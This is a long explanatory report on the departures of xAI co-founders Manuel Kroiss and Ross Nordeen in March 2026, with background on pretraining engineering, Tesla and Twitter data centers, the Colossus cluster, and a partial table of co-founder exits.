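# The departures of Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen from xAI in March 2026

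## What happened in late March 2026, and how it is known

Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen left xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, in the last week of March 2026. They were the last remaining members of the group of eleven who had started xAI with Musk in 2023, so their departures left him as the only founder still at the company. Kroiss led pretraining, the first and most computer-intensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. Nordeen ran operations for Musk. xAI makes Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI in February with its own shares, valuing it at $250 billion.

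Reports that Kroiss was leaving appeared on Wednesday 25 March. Nordeen left on Friday 27 March, and the news site Business Insider reported his departure on Saturday. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026), also published that Saturday, covered both departures and counted all the co-founders as gone. The Next Web reported that Kroiss had told people during March that he was leaving, but it gave no last working day for him. Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years* said only that he had announced that he intended to resign. He may still have been employed at xAI when the headlines said he had left.

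### One report and its echoes

Most of this comes from Business Insider. Wallstreetcn's *All "Co-Founders" Resign, Musk "Completely Restructures" xAI* (2026) traced the Nordeen story to people familiar with the matter, whom Business Insider did not name. The Next Web borrowed Business Insider's description of Nordeen as Musk's "right-hand operator" and kept the word "reportedly" in its headline. Asia Business Daily credited Business Insider for news of the exit and quoted The Next Web on what it meant. By the Monday, Firstpost's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses final co-founders amid exits* (2026) was attributing the story only to "reports". These articles are not separate confirmations, because they rely on the same unnamed sources.

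Those sources still deserve some weight, because Business Insider had followed the xAI exits for weeks and its earlier reports held up. In mid-March it reported that two other co-founders had left the week before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). One of them, Guodong Zhang, announced his own departure, so that part of the report was easy to get right. The other, Zihang Dai, is slightly better evidence of Business Insider's reliability, because in November he appeared as a founder of a different company.

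Asia Business Daily reported that the xAI badge had disappeared from Nordeen's profile on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Outsiders could check this. X lets an organization attach such a badge to the accounts of people who belong to it. The missing badge is consistent with a departure, but it doesn't show when or why he left.

Nobody involved seems to have confirmed the two exits on the record at the time. The Next Web and Firstpost quoted no comment on them from xAI, Musk, Kroiss or Nordeen. By contrast, several co-founders who left earlier had announced their own exits. Wayt's *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* reported that Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba both did so in February, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported Zhang's announcement of 12 March.

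Some of the coverage nonetheless gives the impression that Musk responded, but none of the remarks it quotes confirms that Kroiss or Nordeen had left. Firstpost wrote that he had acknowledged the need for a reset "in response to the exits", and cited his statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". According to Bloomberg Government, Musk posted that statement, along with the remark that xAI was "not built right", on Thursday 12 March, which was 15 days before Nordeen left. Asia Business Daily also quoted Musk, without giving dates, as saying that a company's early stage and its growth stage need different people, and that he regretted very few of the departures. The first of these remarks closely resembles one he made to staff at a February meeting, which Quiroz-Gutierrez cited from the New York Times.

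SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, SOC Investment Group, an adviser to union-affiliated pension funds, complained that SpaceX's amended registration statement of 3 June never disclosed that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March. The filing did refer to continuing "changes in personnel" in SpaceX's AI business, but that phrase could describe almost any staffing change. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported the letter, and SpaceX did not immediately respond to its request for comment. SOC owned no SpaceX stock and had already warned investors about the company's governance. Its letter is good evidence of what SpaceX left out but weaker evidence of the departures themselves, which SOC probably learned about from the press.

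Much better evidence that Kroiss had left came on 24 November 2026, when he, Zhang and Dai announced Epochal, a new company that builds AI to forecast events. Constantin (2026), in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*, covered the launch and named all three as former co-founders of xAI. This confirms that Kroiss left, but does not establish the exact day or his reasons.

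Nordeen's exit has had no such confirmation. Constantin wrote that all of xAI's co-founders had since left, but that statement relies on The Next Web's own coverage from the spring. The evidence for Nordeen's departure is therefore still Business Insider's sources, the missing badge, and the fact that a news site was repeating the count eight months later without a correction. That is enough to accept that he left, but the Friday date is a little less certain because it comes from a single outlet.

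### What xAI is, and who started it

Musk and Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, incorporated a business called X.AI in Nevada in March 2023. Musk announced it publicly on 12 July with a website, where its stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) describes the launch in the context of Musk's long quarrel with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Musk had helped create OpenAI and left its board in 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, and Musk became a frequent public critic. He said he believed Microsoft, which had put some $13 billion into OpenAI, effectively controlled it.

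Musk also accused OpenAI's ChatGPT of being politically biased and irresponsible, according to the Agence France-Presse report *Elon Musk launches xAI to rival OpenAI and Google* in the South China Morning Post. In an April 2023 interview, he said he wanted a "maximum truth-seeking AI". Engadget's *Elon Musk's new AI company aims to understand the true nature* (2023) reported that he had wanted "a third option" alongside OpenAI and Google.

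In March 2023, the month of the Nevada filing, Musk signed a public letter calling on developers to pause the training of powerful AI models for six months. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a former OpenAI board member, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signed such a letter while speeding up his own effort. By April, according to the Financial Times, Musk had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the project and was talking to investors in Tesla and SpaceX about funding it.

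Musk recruited mainly from the companies he meant to compete with. The number eleven comes from the launch website, which listed Musk and eleven others, all men. Engadget printed the names.

| Co-founder | Came to xAI from | Year he left |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | 2024 |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | 2025 |
| Igor Babuschkin | Google DeepMind | 2025 |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft | 2026 |
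| Tony (Yuhuai) Wu | Google | 2026 |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | 2026 |
| Toby Pohlen | Google | 2026 |
| Guodong Zhang | University of Toronto | 2026 |
| Zihang Dai | Google | 2026 |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google | 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | 2026 |

Six of the eleven came from Google or DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory, and Ba and Zhang had been interns at DeepMind. Babuschkin was the chief engineer. Ba was one of the best-known recruits. In 2014 he and Diederik Kingma published Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's internal numbers during training. Metz and McBride called the Adam paper the most cited in artificial intelligence, with 95,460 citations by the launch. On its website, xAI also credited the team with contributions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and to AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system.

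The Next Web referred to "the eleven researchers who left xAI", but Nordeen was an exception. He had been a technical program manager on Tesla's self-driving team, a job coordinating engineering work. His move to xAI was typical of Musk's companies, which often lend each other staff. Tesla engineers had "volunteered" at Twitter after Musk bought it in October 2022, and xAI said at its launch that it would work closely with both companies.

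In March 2025 xAI took over X in an exchange of shares, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined business. Musk said in May that xAI would stop existing as a separate company and become SpaceX's AI division, and in July it took the name SpaceXAI. In October President Trump instructed US federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", and Musk renamed the company again, to SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The company was still called xAI when Kroiss and Nordeen left, and journalists still often use that name, as Constantin did in late November.

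### Eleven, twelve or eight

Reports of the exits give different totals for the founding team, mostly because some count Musk and others don't. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) counted twelve founders, including Musk, in February, when six had left. Wayt used the same total. Without Musk, those six were more than half of the team. A month later Quiroz-Gutierrez, also writing for Fortune, counted nine departures among the eleven co-founders "not named Musk". Eleven is the more useful figure for the events of March, since Musk was never a candidate to leave.

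TelecomLive's *xAI final co-founder Ross Nordeen departs* made a different kind of mistake. Its headline said Musk had lost "all 8 co-founders", although the article gave the size of the original group as eleven. Eight is the number who left between January and March 2026, and TelecomLive listed them as Kroiss, Nordeen, Zhang, Dai, Pohlen, Ba, Wu and Yang. The other three had left earlier. Kosic moved to OpenAI in mid-2024, Szegedy left in February 2025, and Babuschkin left that August. Asia Business Daily correctly reported eleven departures in all, eight of them since January.

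SOC's complaint to the regulator is consistent with the same list. Yang left in January, before SpaceX bought the company, so seven of the eleven left between February and late March. SOC's word "most" is therefore accurate, though the purchase cannot explain the four earlier departures.

According to some accounts of early March, Zhang and Dai left and Nordeen was the only co-founder remaining, which would put Kroiss's exit two or three weeks earlier than the reports of 25 March. Journalism from the time contradicts this. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 16 March that two co-founders remained, and The Next Web identified the two still there in mid-March as Kroiss and Nordeen. Kroiss was telling people that month that he planned to leave, so a later writer could have mistaken his decision for his departure. The contemporary reports are more reliable, and they indicate that Kroiss, the head of pretraining,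 was still at xAI when Musk declared that the company needed rebuilding.

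## Manuel Kroiss and the work of a pretraining lead

Before he led pretraining at xAI, Kroiss worked at DeepMind on software that spreads machine learning across many chips. What xAI lost when he left depends on what a pretraining lead does and how much of the job a successor could learn from the code and records.

### From raw text to predictions

Pretraining begins with a large collection of text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Engineers throw much of it away, including spam, broken pages and duplicates. Duplicates are a problem because a model tends to memorize a passage it sees hundreds of times. Engineers also try to remove the questions in standard tests of AI models, since a model that has seen the answers will get a misleadingly high score. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) says the company could not rule this out for its first model, Grok-1. Its staff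 therefore also tested the model on a Hungarian school-leaving mathematics exam that came out after they had collected the training data, and they graded the answers by hand. Grok-1 scored 59%, compared with 55% for Anthropic's Claude 2 and 68% for OpenAI's GPT-4.

A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more.

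The model processes a stretch of tokens and, at each point, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software scores these predictions with a quantity called the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gave that token, given all the tokens before it. The loss is the average of minus log *p* over all the tokens. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave a 1% chance adds 4.61.

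Training adjusts numbers called the model's parameters. After each batch of text, the software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and these values together form the gradient. An optimizer such as Adam, which Jimmy Ba helped invent, then changes every parameter slightly to lower the loss. A long run repeats this cycle hundreds of thousands of times or more. Training can use trillions of tokens because nobody has to label the text; the correct answer is the next token.

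### The arithmetic of a large run

Engineers estimate the cost of a run with a simple rule:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the gradient takes about four more, which brings the total to six.

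Suppose a company has 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and its software keeps them at 40% of that speed for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. These figures are illustrative and are not those of any Grok model, though the number of chips is close to The Next Web's figure for Colossus, xAI's data center cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. The total number of operations is

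$$200{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 2.07 \times 10^{26}$$

For a model with a trillion parameters, that is enough to train on about 34.6 trillion tokens, or very roughly 26 trillion English words.

The rule counts only active parameters, the ones the model uses for a given token. In many large models, known as mixtures of experts, each token passes through only some parts of the network. xAI's first model was a mixture of experts with 314 billion parameters and used 25% of them on a given token (Willison, *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, 2024), so *N* would be about 79 billion.

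The 40% is the least certain number in the example. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A researcher at one of xAI's rivals told The Information, a technology news site, that most of xAI's competitors struggled to get above 40%. In the spring of 2026 xAI was at about 11%, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. At that rate the same run would take 109 days instead of 30. Going from 11% to 40% would be worth as much as having 3.6 times as many chips, which is why companies pay so much for engineers who can raise the figure. Slow software may not explain the whole shortfall, because chips also sit idle between experiments while researchers study the results. The 11% also describes a company with about 500,000 chips, so it is a poor measure of one team's work.

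### Splitting the work and keeping it going

A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill 25 chips, and the gradient and the optimizer's data need several times more space. Engineers therefore split each copy of the model across a group of chips, putting different layers on different chips and dividing single layers among several chips. They train many such groups at once on different text and average the gradients across all the groups before each update, which keeps the copies identical.

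It also means that the cluster runs only as fast as its slowest part, and that one broken chip can halt all the others. xAI compared a run to a freight train that a single derailed car can pull off the tracks. The causes it listed included loose connections, wrong settings, degraded memory and random bit flips. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 200,000 would have a failure about every 13 minutes.

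Teams usually protect a run by saving checkpoints, copies of the parameters and the optimizer's records from which the run can resume. At that failure rate, a team that saved once an hour would have about a 1% chance of getting from one save to the next without a breakdown. It would have to save much more often, keep spare machines ready, and use software that replaces broken machines automatically. xAI wrote in 2023 that its systems immediately identified and automatically handled every type of failure, but it gave no count of interruptions to support this.

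Sometimes the loss, which should drift downward, suddenly jumps even though all the machines appear healthy. A batch of odd text can cause this, and so can a chip that returns wrong numbers without crashing. Another common cause is too high a learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the parameters. If the loss doesn't soon come back down, the team can return to an earlier checkpoint and then skip the suspect text or lower the learning rate. In the example, going back one day would lose the work done on more than a trillion tokens.

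### What the lead decides

Software can replace a broken machine, but the head of pretraining usually has to decide whether to discard a day of training on 200,000 chips. That person also makes several other decisions before the run begins.

One of them is the data mix, the shares of code, mathematics, ordinary web pages and different languages. A company that wants to sell coding tools will want a larger share of code, which leaves a smaller share for other data. Teams compare mixes by training small models and extrapolating to the large one. The lead has to judge whether a difference between two models a thousandth of the size will persist at full scale, because checking would take as much compute as the run itself.

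Choosing the model's size is a similar bet. In the example, training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 69 trillion tokens would cost the same as training the trillion-parameter one. The smaller model would be cheaper to run, but the team would need twice as much good text. If it didn't have enough, it would have to repeat some, and each repetition helps less than the last.

The lead also decides when to stop a training run. The loss falls more and more slowly as the run goes on, while other teams wait for the chips. If someone finds a serious mistake in the data halfway through, the lead has to choose between finishing a flawed model and starting again.

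At xAI the job probably involved writing code as well. An xAI job advertisement, reposted by Outscal as *Hardcore Engineer*, described a flat organization that expected every employee to be hands-on. xAI was looking for pretraining infrastructure engineers who could build distributed training systems and find out why groups of machines were running below full speed.

### Kroiss at DeepMind and xAI

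Kroiss's published work is about this kind of engineering. He had worked at Google and DeepMind, according to Fortune (2023). In 2021 he was an author of at least three papers on training systems. The papers grew out of work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, for example by playing a video game.

*Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, Kroiss et al., 2021) describes two systems for doing this on TPUs, Google's AI chips. It lists Kroiss and two others as equal contributors. The first system, Anakin, puts the game and the learning program on the same chip, copies both onto every available chip, and averages the copies' updates. Researchers can expand it, potentially to 2,048 processor cores, by changing one setting. In tests with 16 to 128 cores, its speed rose almost in proportion to their number. The second system,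 Sebulba, is for games that cannot run on a TPU. It runs them on ordinary processors and divides the TPU's eight cores between choosing moves and learning from the results. Sebulba could train a program on 200 million frames of an Atari game in about an hour, for about $2.88 of rented computing. Pretraining uses the same basic method of copying the program and averaging the updates, at a vastly larger scale.

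Kroiss was also the last of seven authors on a paper about handling data, a position that often goes to a senior member of the team. *Reverb* (Cassirer, Barth-Maron et al., 2021) describes a system that stores what game-playing programs produce until the learning programs need it. The system can serve thousands of programs at once, and it can make either side wait so that the learners reuse each piece of experience a set number of times on average. Researchers can time its checkpoints to match those of the network, but saving one blocks all other requests, sometimes for several minutes. Pretraining teams face the same trade-off between losing work and spending time on saving it.

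Kroiss was sixth of eight authors on the third paper, *Launchpad* (Yang, Barth-Maron and colleagues, 2021). *Launchpad* offered researchers who are not experts in distributed systems a simpler way to define and start programs that run on many machines.

All this is good evidence that Kroiss could build the systems for large training runs, but not that he could choose a data mix for a language model, since a reinforcement learning program generates its own data as it plays. He presumably learned that part of the job later.

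xAI built its training software in 2023 using JAX, the Google library for numerical computing that Podracer also used; Rust, a programming language designed to prevent many common bugs; and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. Within four months of the company's launch, the team had trained Grok-0, a prototype with 33 billion parameters, and then Grok-1. xAI reported that Grok-0 approached the scores of Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 with half the training resources. If the two models were trained on a similar number of tokens, the 6*ND* rule accounts for that saving, because Grok-0 had about half as many parameters. Getting similar results from a smaller model was harder. Grok-0 scored 65.7% to LLaMA 2's 68.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 39.7% to LLaMA 2's 29.9% on a test of writing code.

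xAI signed the announcement as a team and did not say who had built what. Kroiss's experience with JAX and his later position make it likely that he had a large part in the software, but that is an inference. JAX seems to have remained important at the company. An xAI advertisement on the jobs site of Two Sigma Ventures, an investment firm, sought engineers to develop in-house JAX features for two generations of Nvidia chips.

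Kroiss's responsibilities changed on 11 February 2026, when Musk divided xAI into four areas after Tony Wu and Ba resigned. Reuters' *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that Kroiss would head coding models and machine learning infrastructure. Aman Madaan, who was not a co-founder, would lead work on Grok's main model. The Next Web still described Kroiss as leader of the pretraining team in March. Both accounts can be right, since pretraining depends heavily on infrastructure, but it is unclear whether Kroiss or Madaan made the final decisions about the main model's data and size during Kroiss's last weeks at xAI.

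TechCentral.ie's *Void of tech talent at Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) called the coding job a promotion, but also reported that the project Kroiss was taking over had already fallen short of Musk's ambitions. Musk told staff that he expected Grok Code to become "state of the art" within two to three months. Reports that Kroiss was leaving came only six weeks later, and by then Musk had already said that the coding tools did not work. Six weeks is not much longer than the single training run in the example, so the state of the tools in March is weak evidence of how well Kroiss did the new job.

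### What stays when the lead leaves

Most of what a pretraining team produces stays with the company, including the training code, the filtered data, the checkpoints and the logs of earlier runs. A successor can load the settings of the last run and start it again. xAI chose its tools partly for ease of maintenance. In 2023 it wrote that Rust let its engineers change a program and expect it to run for months with minimal supervision.

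Records usually preserve what a team did much better than why it did it. A settings file will contain the share of code in the data, but often not the other mixes the team tried or why it dropped them. The public release of Grok-1 in March 2024 is an extreme case. xAI published the model's code and parameters, a download of about 318 gigabytes, so anyone with enough hardware could run it. But Willison pointed out that xAI disclosed very little about the training data beyond the fact that there was a lot of text, so outsiders had no way to repeat the work that produced the model. xAI's own staff had far more information.

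Even when a team keeps good records, an experienced lead knows things that rarely get written down, such as which jumps in the loss are harmless and which promising results from small models have misled the team before. A successor can rediscover them, but that takes time on the cluster. Colleagues who worked on the same runs will know many of them too, so the team loses much more knowledge if they also leave.

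Some of the code Kroiss left behind was also about to become obsolete. In May 2026 Musk said that a new training system, written mostly in the programming language C, was almost finished and would train Grok 5 on 220,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. According to Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026), he claimed it could be more than ten times as fast as JAX on very large jobs. That is hard to reconcile with the memo's figure of 11%, because ten times that would be 110% of what the chips can do. Musk may have had a slower baseline in mind, or a switch to less precise numbers, which the chips can process faster.

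Replacing JAX would make Kroiss's knowledge of the old software less useful to xAI, whatever the real gain, so his departure would matter less in that respect. His experience in choosing data and rescuing troubled training runs would have been just as useful with the new system, but by November he had his own company, Epochal.

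## Ross Nordeen, from Tesla's data centers to Musk's chief operator

Before joining xAI, Ross Nordeen was a technical program manager at Tesla on the team behind Autopilot, the carmaker's driver-assistance system. Wallstreetcn reported that he also helped build the data centers that train Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software.

### Why a car needs a data center

Full Self-Driving uses neural networks to interpret video from the car's cameras and decide how to drive. The car's computer can run a trained network but is far too small to train one, so Tesla trains the networks elsewhere.

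The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International described the process as a loop that begins on the road. A network runs in "shadow mode", making predictions as the car moves but not controlling it. The system records the predictions and logs the mistakes. Engineers use these cases to build a training set of difficult and varied scenes, since the network would learn little from hours of uneventful highway driving.

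Many of these clips need labels, unlike the text in pretraining. A network learning to recognize objects needs the right answers, such as the position of each vehicle and lane line, and people or other software must supply them. For a network that plans the car's path, the route a human driver took can serve as the answer. Musk's cousin James worked on that approach at Tesla. The cluster then trains the network on the clips repeatedly, and Tesla sends the improved version back to the cars.

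At one stage the training set held about a million ten-second clips, or roughly 2,800 hours of driving, and took up 1.5 petabytes, about 1.5 gigabytes per clip. Tesla processed it on a cluster of 5,760 Nvidia A100 chips, which Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, presented in 2021. Nvidia gave the cluster's speed as 1.8 exaflops (1.8 billion billion operations a second). That figure is one chip's advertised top speed multiplied by 5,760, so real training would have been slower. Tesla later expanded the cluster to 7,360 chips, according to Teslarati.

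### What a technical program manager does

In a job listing for its data centers, Tesla describes a technical program manager as someone who coordinates engineers, supply chain and operations staff, and outside vendors to design, build and expand computing clusters. The manager makes sure that everything arrives in the right order and works together, but usually doesn't design the cooling system or write the training code.

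Getting electricity often takes longest. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, so 5,760 of them need about 2.3 megawatts, not counting other equipment. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. The chips also need a fast network because they constantly exchange gradients during training. Even with every chip installed, a cluster can't run until its power transformer arrives, so a good program manager spends much of the time working out which delay will hold up everything else.

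Some delays are beyond the manager's control. Electrek's *Tesla loses manager behind its Cortex supercomputer to OpenAI* reported that the person who had this job on Cortex had left. Cortex was a later Tesla cluster in Austin, with a first phase of about 100 megawatts. It was already behind schedule, and Musk had redirected Nvidia computers meant for it.

Much less is known about what Nordeen did at Tesla. IQ.wiki's *Ross Nordeen* calls his work "foundational" to the growth of Tesla's computing, but it is a weak source for that judgment. News reports don't identify the clusters he worked on, the size of his team or any decision he made. Tesla built Cortex after he left for xAI, so he probably worked on the earlier A100 systems.

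### Choosing who stayed at Twitter

Nordeen first became known outside Tesla through his work at Twitter, which Musk bought for $44 billion in October 2022. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk*, as summarized by Robison (2023) in *To judge who Twitter should lay off*, Musk brought in about 36 engineers from Tesla and SpaceX, led by James Musk, his brother Andrew, and Nordeen. James had apparently met Nordeen while traveling.

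The three had to assess the code, output and attitudes of more than 2,000 Twitter engineers and decide who should keep their jobs. Split equally among the whole group, the work would have meant judging more than 55 people each in about a week. Musk wanted the layoffs finished before 1 November, when bonuses and stock grants were due, but Twitter's personnel staff warned him that the legal penalties would cost far more than the bonuses. On 3 November he fired half the company, including 90% of some infrastructure teams.

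Twitter's managers protested that the service would crash. Nordeen and Dhaval Shroff, another Tesla engineer in the group, got their authority at Twitter from Musk. Shroff recalled telling the managers, "Elon has asked for this, and this is how he operates."

### The Sacramento servers

In December 2022 Musk wanted to close a Twitter data center in Sacramento that cost about $100 million a year, and move its servers to Portland, Oregon. The manager responsible said a safe move would take six to nine months. Musk told her to do it in 90 days or resign, as The Asia Business Daily's *Moving?* also recounted.

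Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day* reproduced much of Isaacson's account of what followed. James suggested during a flight to Austin that they move the servers themselves, and Musk had the pilot turn back to Sacramento. The room held about 5,200 refrigerator-sized racks, each weighing about 2,500 pounds. Musk pried open the floor with a pocket knife, crawled underneath and unplugged a server. Nothing obvious went wrong, so he decided to go ahead with the move.

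His helpers rolled the racks onto a truck without crates or padding. One helper, "Ross", called the job "terrifying". NTT, which ran the building, ordered them to stop after four racks, but Musk refused. James hired a cheap moving company and promised its workers a dollar for every extra server. Nobody had wiped the users' data first, so the team padlocked the trucks and tracked the servers with Apple AirTags.

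The passages in Techdirt give only a first name, but "Ross" is almost certainly Nordeen. Isaacson calls Musk's helpers there "the musketeers", and Business Insider's *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk* identified Nordeen as one of the biography's "three musketeers". He was also the third member of the trio that had judged Twitter's engineers.

Futurism's *Elon Musk Frantically Moved Twitter Servers Himself, Eventually Realized His Mistake* reported that more than 700 servers were moved in three days. The hardware reached Portland safely, but the site was unstable for the next two months. Twitter's code contained about 70,000 direct references to Sacramento, so parts of the service still depended on machines that were no longer there. In March 2023 Musk called the shutdown a mistake and said nobody had told him about the references. But the manager had told him that Sacramento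 still needed to handle traffic, and he had cut her explanation short. In April he told the BBC that the shutdown had been "quite catastrophic", as Fortune (2023) reported.

The episode is decent evidence that Nordeen would carry out an order quickly even when it frightened him. It is unknown whether he argued against it.

Tesla soon took over the space that Twitter had left. Walter-Warner (2023) wrote in *Elon Musk does a U-turn on Sacramento data centers* that Tesla planned to use the site for machine learning and AI, although Musk had called Sacramento "possibly the worst place to have a data center". Fitting out the space would have suited Nordeen's skills, but the coverage of the lease doesn't mention him.

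### Musk's right-hand operator

Business Insider called Nordeen a "right-hand operator", which was not a formal title. IQ.wiki lists him as a "Member of the Technical Staff", a title AI companies use for many kinds of engineers and researchers. In November 2025, The Information called him Musk's "de facto chief of staff" in its organization chart of xAI. According to Wallstreetcn, he reported directly to Musk, coordinated the company's priorities and made sure people acted on them.

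No detailed account of Nordeen's working days has come out, but an invented example shows the ordinary work of a chief of staff. Suppose the pretraining and video teams both want the same 10,000 chips for a month. The chief of staff has to ask Musk to choose, or know him well enough to predict his answer, and then tell the losing team, change the schedule and check a week later that the other team has the chips.

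Musk particularly needed such a person. In *The top power players at Elon Musk's OpenAI competitor, xAI*, Beltran (2025) wrote that he relied on "trusted lieutenants" there because he was also running five other companies and a federal cost-cutting project. xAI did not respond to questions, so Beltran had to piece together the list of executives from news reports, filings and social media. That secrecy is one reason so little is known about Nordeen.

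An unnamed former colleague described Nordeen to Business Insider as "Musk's handler", which suggests that he managed Musk as well as working for him. Isaacson wrote that Musk's most valuable lieutenants at Tesla and SpaceX had learned to deflect his bad ideas and give him unwelcome news gradually. If Nordeen could do that, he was very valuable to xAI, but a single colleague's use of the word "handler" is weak evidence that he could.

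### Building Colossus

xAI's biggest construction job during Nordeen's time there was Colossus, its cluster in Memphis. Its first version had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and xAI saved time by putting them in a disused Electrolux appliance factory. According to Infrastructure Research's *The Factory That Changed Everything*, the building had stood empty since 2020 and already had an industrial electricity supply and floors strong enough for server racks.

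Kennedy reported in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* that the teams built the cluster in 122 days. Supermicro, a supplier to the project, sponsored that article. Nvidia, which sold xAI the chips, gave the same figure. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) repeated it and wrote that xAI had built the cluster "from scratch", which slightly overstates the work because the building already existed.

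It isn't clear when the 122 days began. Fortune (2024) reported that Colossus came online over the Labor Day weekend. Counting back from Labor Day, 2 September, gives a start in early May. That fits the work on the site's electrical substation, which xAI finished in August after 97 days and so must have started between late April and late May. Infrastructure Research counts from December 2023, when a company called Phoenix LLC bought the factory for $35 million, but the sale doesn't show that xAI had begun building. The 122 days probably exclude the search for a site and at least some of the planning.

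Sources disagree about what a second figure, 19 days, measures. Glenn K. Lockwood, citing Nvidia, gives it as the time between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training. Wikipedia's *Colossus (supercomputer)* gives it as the time between the idea for the project and xAI being ready to build. Nvidia's version is more credible, since the company took part in the work. Training could begin on some of the 100,000 chips while workers connected the rest, so Nvidia's version doesn't mean that xAI installed all of them in 19 days.

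The factory had 8 megawatts of power, but the chips alone needed about 70, because an H100 draws up to 700 watts. In July 2024 the local utility agreed to supply 50 megawatts and committed to 150 later. xAI built the substation itself and also used gas turbines on site, so it could start before the full grid supply was ready. By September 2025 the cluster had grown to about 230,000 chips and 300 megawatts, and xAI has since rented it to Anthropic.

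Nordeen's role in the construction is mostly guesswork, and the evidence is far too thin to credit him with running it. He had worked on training data centers at Tesla and was at xAI throughout the build, so he probably helped with schedules and suppliers or passed Musk's decisions to the people on site. But none of the accounts of the build mentions him, and the senior xAI official Wikipedia names in Memphis is Brent Mayo. The descriptions of Nordeen as Musk's chief of staff also date from late 2025 and 2026, so he may have had a narrower job in 2024.

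### Losing an operator

Nordeen's data center experience would be useful to many companies, as the Cortex manager's move to OpenAI suggests. But he couldn't take Musk's trust to another employer, and xAI couldn't hire anyone from outside Musk's circle who already had it. Nordeen had worked for Musk at Tesla and Twitter before xAI existed. A newcomer with the same technical background would need time to learn when Musk's orders were open to argument, and the staff would need time to believe that the newcomer spoke for Musk.

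But Musk had other people he trusted. Ganesh Venkataramanan left Tesla in 2023 after five years running Dojo, its project to build a training supercomputer of its own design. Peter Bannon, who had already worked at Tesla for seven years, replaced him, though Fortune reported the change as a setback. Musk could likewise replace Nordeen with someone who already worked for him, and managers from Tesla and SpaceX were already moving into xAI. Finding a new head of pretraining at a carmaker or a rocket company would be harder, so Nordeen's exit probably did less direct damage to Grok than the loss of an equally senior researcher.

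Nordeen's departure was more of a surprise. The former colleague who called him Musk's handler told Business Insider, "I thought he'd go down with the ship." He abruptly lost access to xAI's systems and disappeared from a group chat with Musk and hundreds of engineers. He later posted a photo of a hiking trail with the caption "Touching some grass", internet slang for spending time offline. Employers often cut off access this suddenly when they fire someone, but they may also do it when a person with wide access resigns, so the loss of access doesn't show whether Nordeen quit or Musk pushed him out.

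## How the founding team emptied, and why

Nordeen was the eighth co-founder to leave xAI in 66 days, counting from Greg Yang's announcement on 20 January 2026. Only three had left in the two and a half years before that. A good explanation has to account for why so many left so close together, as well as why each man left.

### Eleven exits

The table shows what each co-founder did at xAI, when he left, and the reason he gave publicly. "None" means that press coverage of his exit quoted no reason from him, even if reporters suggested one.

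| Co-founder | Work at xAI | Exit | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | April 2024 | None; he returned to OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Research | February 2025 | None |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 | To start a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | Research | 20 January 2026 | Lyme disease |
| Tony Wu | Head of the reasoning team | 9 or 10 February 2026 | None |
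| Jimmy Ba | Head of research and safety | 10 February 2026 | To "recalibrate" his view of the big picture |
| Toby Pohlen | Head of Macrohard | 26 February 2026 | To rest and think about what to do next |
| Zihang Dai | Coding models | Early March 2026, probably 9–12 March | None |
| Guodong Zhang | Image and video generation, coding | 12 March 2026 | None |
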